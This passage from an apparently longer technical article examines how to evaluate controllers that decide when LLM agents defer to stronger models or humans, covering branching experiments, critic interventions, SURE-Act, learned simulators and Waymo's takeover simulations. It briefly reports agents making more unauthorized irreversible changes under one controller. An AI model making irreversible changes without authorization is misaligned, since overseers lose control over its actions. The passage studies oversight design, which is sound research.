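However, passing steps to GPT-5.2 at random achieved 77%, so most of the improvement came from involving the larger model at all. The uncertainty score added about 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 3. The agent also got control back after each deferred step and had no option to quit, so the system rarely had to choose between rescuing a task and abandoning it.

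### The cost of collecting branches

Running both branches took Zhang and colleagues about twice as long as letting the agent continue alone. Replaying to points in the middle of a run was even slower, and a set of 50 tasks took between 4 and 17 hours. Once trained, the controller needed 1.4 milliseconds per decision.

A developer doesn't have to execute every branch. In a version with four choices, Zhang and colleagues started with the outcomes of continuing, then added other branches where the model's predictions were least certain. Adding a quarter of the other branches this way gave 92% of the improvement from adding all of them, compared with 79% for a quarter chosen at random.

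### Accurate warnings that make an agent worse

Interventions can also break runs that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether a run will fail. Given one failing and one successful example, the critic assigned the higher risk to the failing one about 94% of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded a threshold, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

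On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 solved 64% of questions without intervention and at most 38% with it. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70% with the best version and lost up to 4 points with the others. Qwen-3-8B solved 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% when a random rule intervened about as often as the critic. Most of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on course to solve the question.

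Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that an intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive when p > d / (r + d).

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervening turned 12% of the failures into successes but 56% of the successes into failures, so it helps only when the agent fails more than 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12) = 82% of the time. The pilot's failure rate was above that threshold, and in the full test the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

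Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot like this before deployment. It compares the same tasks with and without intervention, so it is a coarse form of branching with a single branch point at the start. The pilot needs enough successes and failures. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time produces only about five successes in 50 runs, far too few to estimate d unless each task runs several times.

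Chance also affects r and d. If an agent solves each task with probability 0.5, rerunning it without any intervention "rescues" half of the failures and "ruins" half of the successes on average. The average net change is still zero, but r and d on their own are weak evidence about the intervention.

On HotpotQA, a perfect critic that intervened only in failing runs would have raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate by 7.7 percentage points, while always choosing the better of two complete runs would have raised it by 11. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and allowing every alternative the same number of attempts.

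A critic can also look accurate just by identifying hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. This better tests whether a critic can detect that a particular run has gone wrong, but it doesn't show whether anyone could fix that run.

### SURE-Act

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied branching to agents that talk to a simulated user and operate tools in the ToolSandbox test environment. Their controller, SURE-Act, chooses whether to ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. Asking the user is the closest of these to deferring.

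At each of 1,036 decision points, they copied the environment, forced each permitted choice for one turn, and then let the agent finish as usual. This gave 3,115 outcomes. The score of a choice was

y = s − λ · c − η · r,

where s is task success, c is the cost of the interaction, and r is 1 if the agent made an irreversible change without the required authorization. Both weights, λ and η, were 1.

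SURE-Act predicts the three parts separately and combines them with the same formula. Good predictions aren't always enough to choose well, because the scores at one decision point may differ only slightly. Training therefore also uses a ranking loss. If choice a scored higher than choice b by a gap g, and Q̂ is the predicted score, the loss for the pair is

max( 0, g − (Q̂(a) − Q̂(b)) ).

Suppose looking something up scored 0.7 and asking the user scored 0.5, and the model predicted 0.60 and 0.55. The real gap is 0.20 and the predicted gap is 0.05, so the loss is 0.15. The loss is zero when the predicted gap is at least as large as the real one.

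The ranking loss raised the average score of the chosen actions by 0.031 at stored decision points. In complete tasks, the controller raised ToolSandbox's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.034 with Qwen3-8B. On 89 task families not used in development, the improvements were 0.058 with Qwen3-4B, 0.022 with Qwen3-8B and 0.025 with Qwen3-14B.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues split the same 82 task families into training and test sets hundreds of times, which doesn't show how the results would vary with different families. When they resampled the families instead, the interval for Qwen3-8B's gain ran from −0.019 to 0.080. On the 89 new families, the intervals for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also included zero.

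On the new families, the controller's choices at stored decision points were no better than always using the best single action. In complete tasks, a schedule that forced one fixed action about as often as SURE-Act intervened did somewhat worse than SURE-Act, but the difference was within the noise. It is therefore unclear whether the learned choices caused the improvement. The agents also made more unauthorized irreversible changes with the controller than without it, so the higher scores don't mean it made them safer.

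### One run per branch

Most of these experiments ran each branch once, although the same choice can lead to a different outcome the next time. Zhang and colleagues repeated the branches five times at 72 decision points in ALFWorld, and the best choice changed at only 3 of them. When Liu and colleagues ran three repetitions in ToolSandbox, the best choice changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even though they had turned off random sampling in the language model. The results may differ because an expert planner in ALFWorld either completes the chore or fails, while the choices in ToolSandbox often lead to similar scores.

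With noisy labels, the ranking loss can favor the wrong choice however many cases there are. Suppose deferring scores 0.1 less than acting 89% of the time, because of the cost of a review, and 0.9 more the other 11% of the time, because the reviewer prevents a serious error. On average, deferring is better by 0.11 × 0.9 − 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.01. But if each choice has one run per case, acting wins 89% of the comparisons, so a model trained with the ranking loss learns to rank acting higher. Liu and colleagues prove this with the same numbers. This is a serious weakness for deferral, which is often worthwhile because it prevents rare but severe failures.

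Noise also inflates regret when regret is measured against the better of the two realized outcomes. If acting and deferring each succeed half of the time, independently, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. Every controller then has a regret of 0.25, even though none could succeed more than half of the time. In ToolSandbox, choosing in hindsight the best of four runs of the same unmodified agent raised the score by 0.036 on the new task families.

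The inflation is the same for every controller tested on the same branches, so it cancels out when they are compared. Zhang and colleagues' reduction from 0.51 to 0.09 is therefore sound, but part of the remaining 0.09 may be luck that no controller could have predicted.

Stopping branches early can also corrupt the labels. In a second environment, Liu and colleagues saved time by stopping each branch after a fixed number of turns. The environment scored unfinished tasks as zero, and only a handover ended a task immediately. Handing over was therefore the only choice that could score above zero, and the controllers picked it in all 6,771 test decisions. Liu and colleagues report this as a fault in the labels, so the result doesn't show when those agents should defer.

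### Controllers that intervene more than once

A branch measures the effect of one intervention followed by the agent's usual behavior. A deployed controller intervenes repeatedly, so the agent soon reaches situations that the training branches didn't cover.

When SURE-Act stayed active throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the overall score by 0.071. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the controller overrode the agent at 23% of decision points and raised the overall score by 0.034 instead of lowering it.

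The opposite problem arises when a controller can wait. In Zhang and colleagues' training branches, an agent that continued had to finish alone, but in the online test the controller could still hand over later. Suppose an agent would succeed 40% of the time alone and an expert would succeed 70% of the time if called now. If the expert would still have a 70% chance after the agent took one more step, waiting would lose almost nothing, but the training label would still count continuing as 30 percentage points worse. A developer can reduce this error by branching again with the new controller switched on, so that each branch continues as it would in deployment.

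### The human is still missing

The agents in these experiments handed tasks to a planner, another language model or a simulated user, never to a person. A developer can run all three as often as necessary.

A developer could give saved tasks to human reviewers and let them finish in a copy of the environment. This would reveal what a human would have done in cases the agent handled alone. It would take reviewers' time but wouldn't harm any customer. Each reviewer should see a task only once, because remembering how one branch ended would bias their decisions in the other. Reviewers would also need to work under normal conditions, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

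Branches in which a stronger model takes over can't replace branches in which a person does. A controller trained on the model's branches learns which tasks that model can rescue instead of which tasks a person can. A person may be better at settling an ambiguous request but worse at reading a long log.

### Learned models of the environment

The refund shop can copy its database, but it has to simulate how a customer would have reacted to a different decision.

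*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* describes one such simulator, ADWM, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues train on logged runs. It turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the history and the agent's latest action. To evaluate a new agent, they have it respond to each observation the simulator produces until the task ends. A separate part of the simulator predicts the rewards, and averaging these over many simulated runs gives the estimate of the agent's performance.

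ADWM was tested on four benchmarks, including ALFWorld and a simulated web shop. Each agent was run in five versions, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones, to check whether ADWM ranked the versions correctly. ADWM's rank correlation averaged 0.82 over six tests, where 1 means a perfect order and −1 a reversed one. Self-normalized weighting averaged 0.48, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and plain weighting −0.61.

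This is easier than evaluating a deferral rule, because an agent that acts at random more often will usually do worse. Five versions are also very few, and in one ALFWorld test the correlation was 0.67 with an interval from −0.91 to 1. The ADWM tests also measured only the ranking, while a shop deciding whether deferring gains more than a review costs needs to know the size of the difference.

A further reason to distrust the absolute values is that ADWM steers the simulation toward observations that make the tested agent's later actions more likely. A customer's answer to a message doesn't depend on which agent wrote it, so an accurate simulator wouldn't need this steering. The steering formula omits a division by the old agent's action probabilities. With the division restored, the steering term always equals 1 and has no effect. The steering did seem to improve the ranking. Removing it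 lowered the correlation in the web shop from 0.90 to 0.30, although that comparison used a single random seed.

### Simulated driver takeovers at Waymo

Self-driving cars raised the same problem before language-model agents did. During road tests, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car seems about to make a mistake. Nobody then sees what the car would have done.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company Waymo filled this gap for 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019:

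1. Start the simulation just before the takeover, with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and run the software version that was driving at the time.
2. Check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If so, replace the recorded path with a model of how that person would have reacted, including a reaction time and limits on braking and steering.
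4. If the two still collide, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step is necessary because other people respond to the car. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and kept driving. The car behind had no reason to brake, so a simulation that replayed that car's recorded path might show a rear-end collision that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

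More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so few of them prevented a collision. But the simulations added 29 contacts to the 18 that actually happened. These counts also cover 65,000 miles driven without an operator. Five of the eight most severe contacts were simulated, so without the simulations the record would have omitted most of the serious collisions that the software might have caused.

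The method works relatively well here because the simulation covers only a few seconds, and physics limits what can happen in that time. Still, Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive". Their model gives each road user a single fixed response, but real drivers react at different speeds. A slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a collision.

Waymo's later figures for cars without a human driver didn't need this step, since nobody could take over. All 20 contacts in the data it published in 2023 were real. An organization can get such data only after it trusts the system enough to remove the human.

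The simulations also estimate only what the car would have done if the operator hadn't taken over, not what the operator would have done during the miles the car drove alone. Even the first kind of estimate is harder for the refund agent, because the shop would have to simulate sixty days of a customer's behavior, with no physics to limit the possibilities.

### Simulators are weakest where agents defer

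An agent should defer when it is likely to go wrong, but its logs often cover those situations worst. In tests by Piatrashyn and colleagues, the agent's uncertainty was higher on a step that GPT-5.2 judged wrong than on one it judged correct about 71% of the time. A rule that defers on high uncertainty therefore keeps many wrong steps out of the agent's record, so a simulator trained on that record has few examples of what happens when the agent acts in such situations.

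Suppose the refund shop builds a simulator from its log. The simulator correctly predicts that the agent succeeds on 95% of executed requests. It extrapolates from those requests and the approved proposals to predict that the agent would have succeeded on 85% of the 2,000 deferred requests. The estimate from the random sample in the earlier example was about 64%.

Averaged over all 10,000 requests, the simulator's error is only 0.2 × 21 = 4.2 percentage points, but all of it comes from the deferred requests, which are the ones that matter for deciding when to defer. Humans succeeded on 90% of these requests, so the simulator estimates that deferring gains 5 points, just enough to justify the reviews. The real gain is 26 points. Testing the simulator on more executed requests wouldn't reveal the error.

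Deferring on one step also changes the steps that follow. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose their threshold from runs in which the smaller model acted alone. When the larger model took some of the steps, the smaller model's uncertainty on later steps changed, so the number of deferrals did not quite match the plan. The effect was minor in their tests, but a simulator trained only on the smaller model's runs would be subject to the same shift.

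The shop can correct its simulator by using the simulated outcomes as the outcome model in the doubly robust formula, together with the random sample from the deferred requests. Forty executed proposals would be enough to reveal an error of this size. The shop can't run this check for actions too dangerous to execute at random. For those, only a copy of the environment that behaves like the real one can show what the agent would have done.
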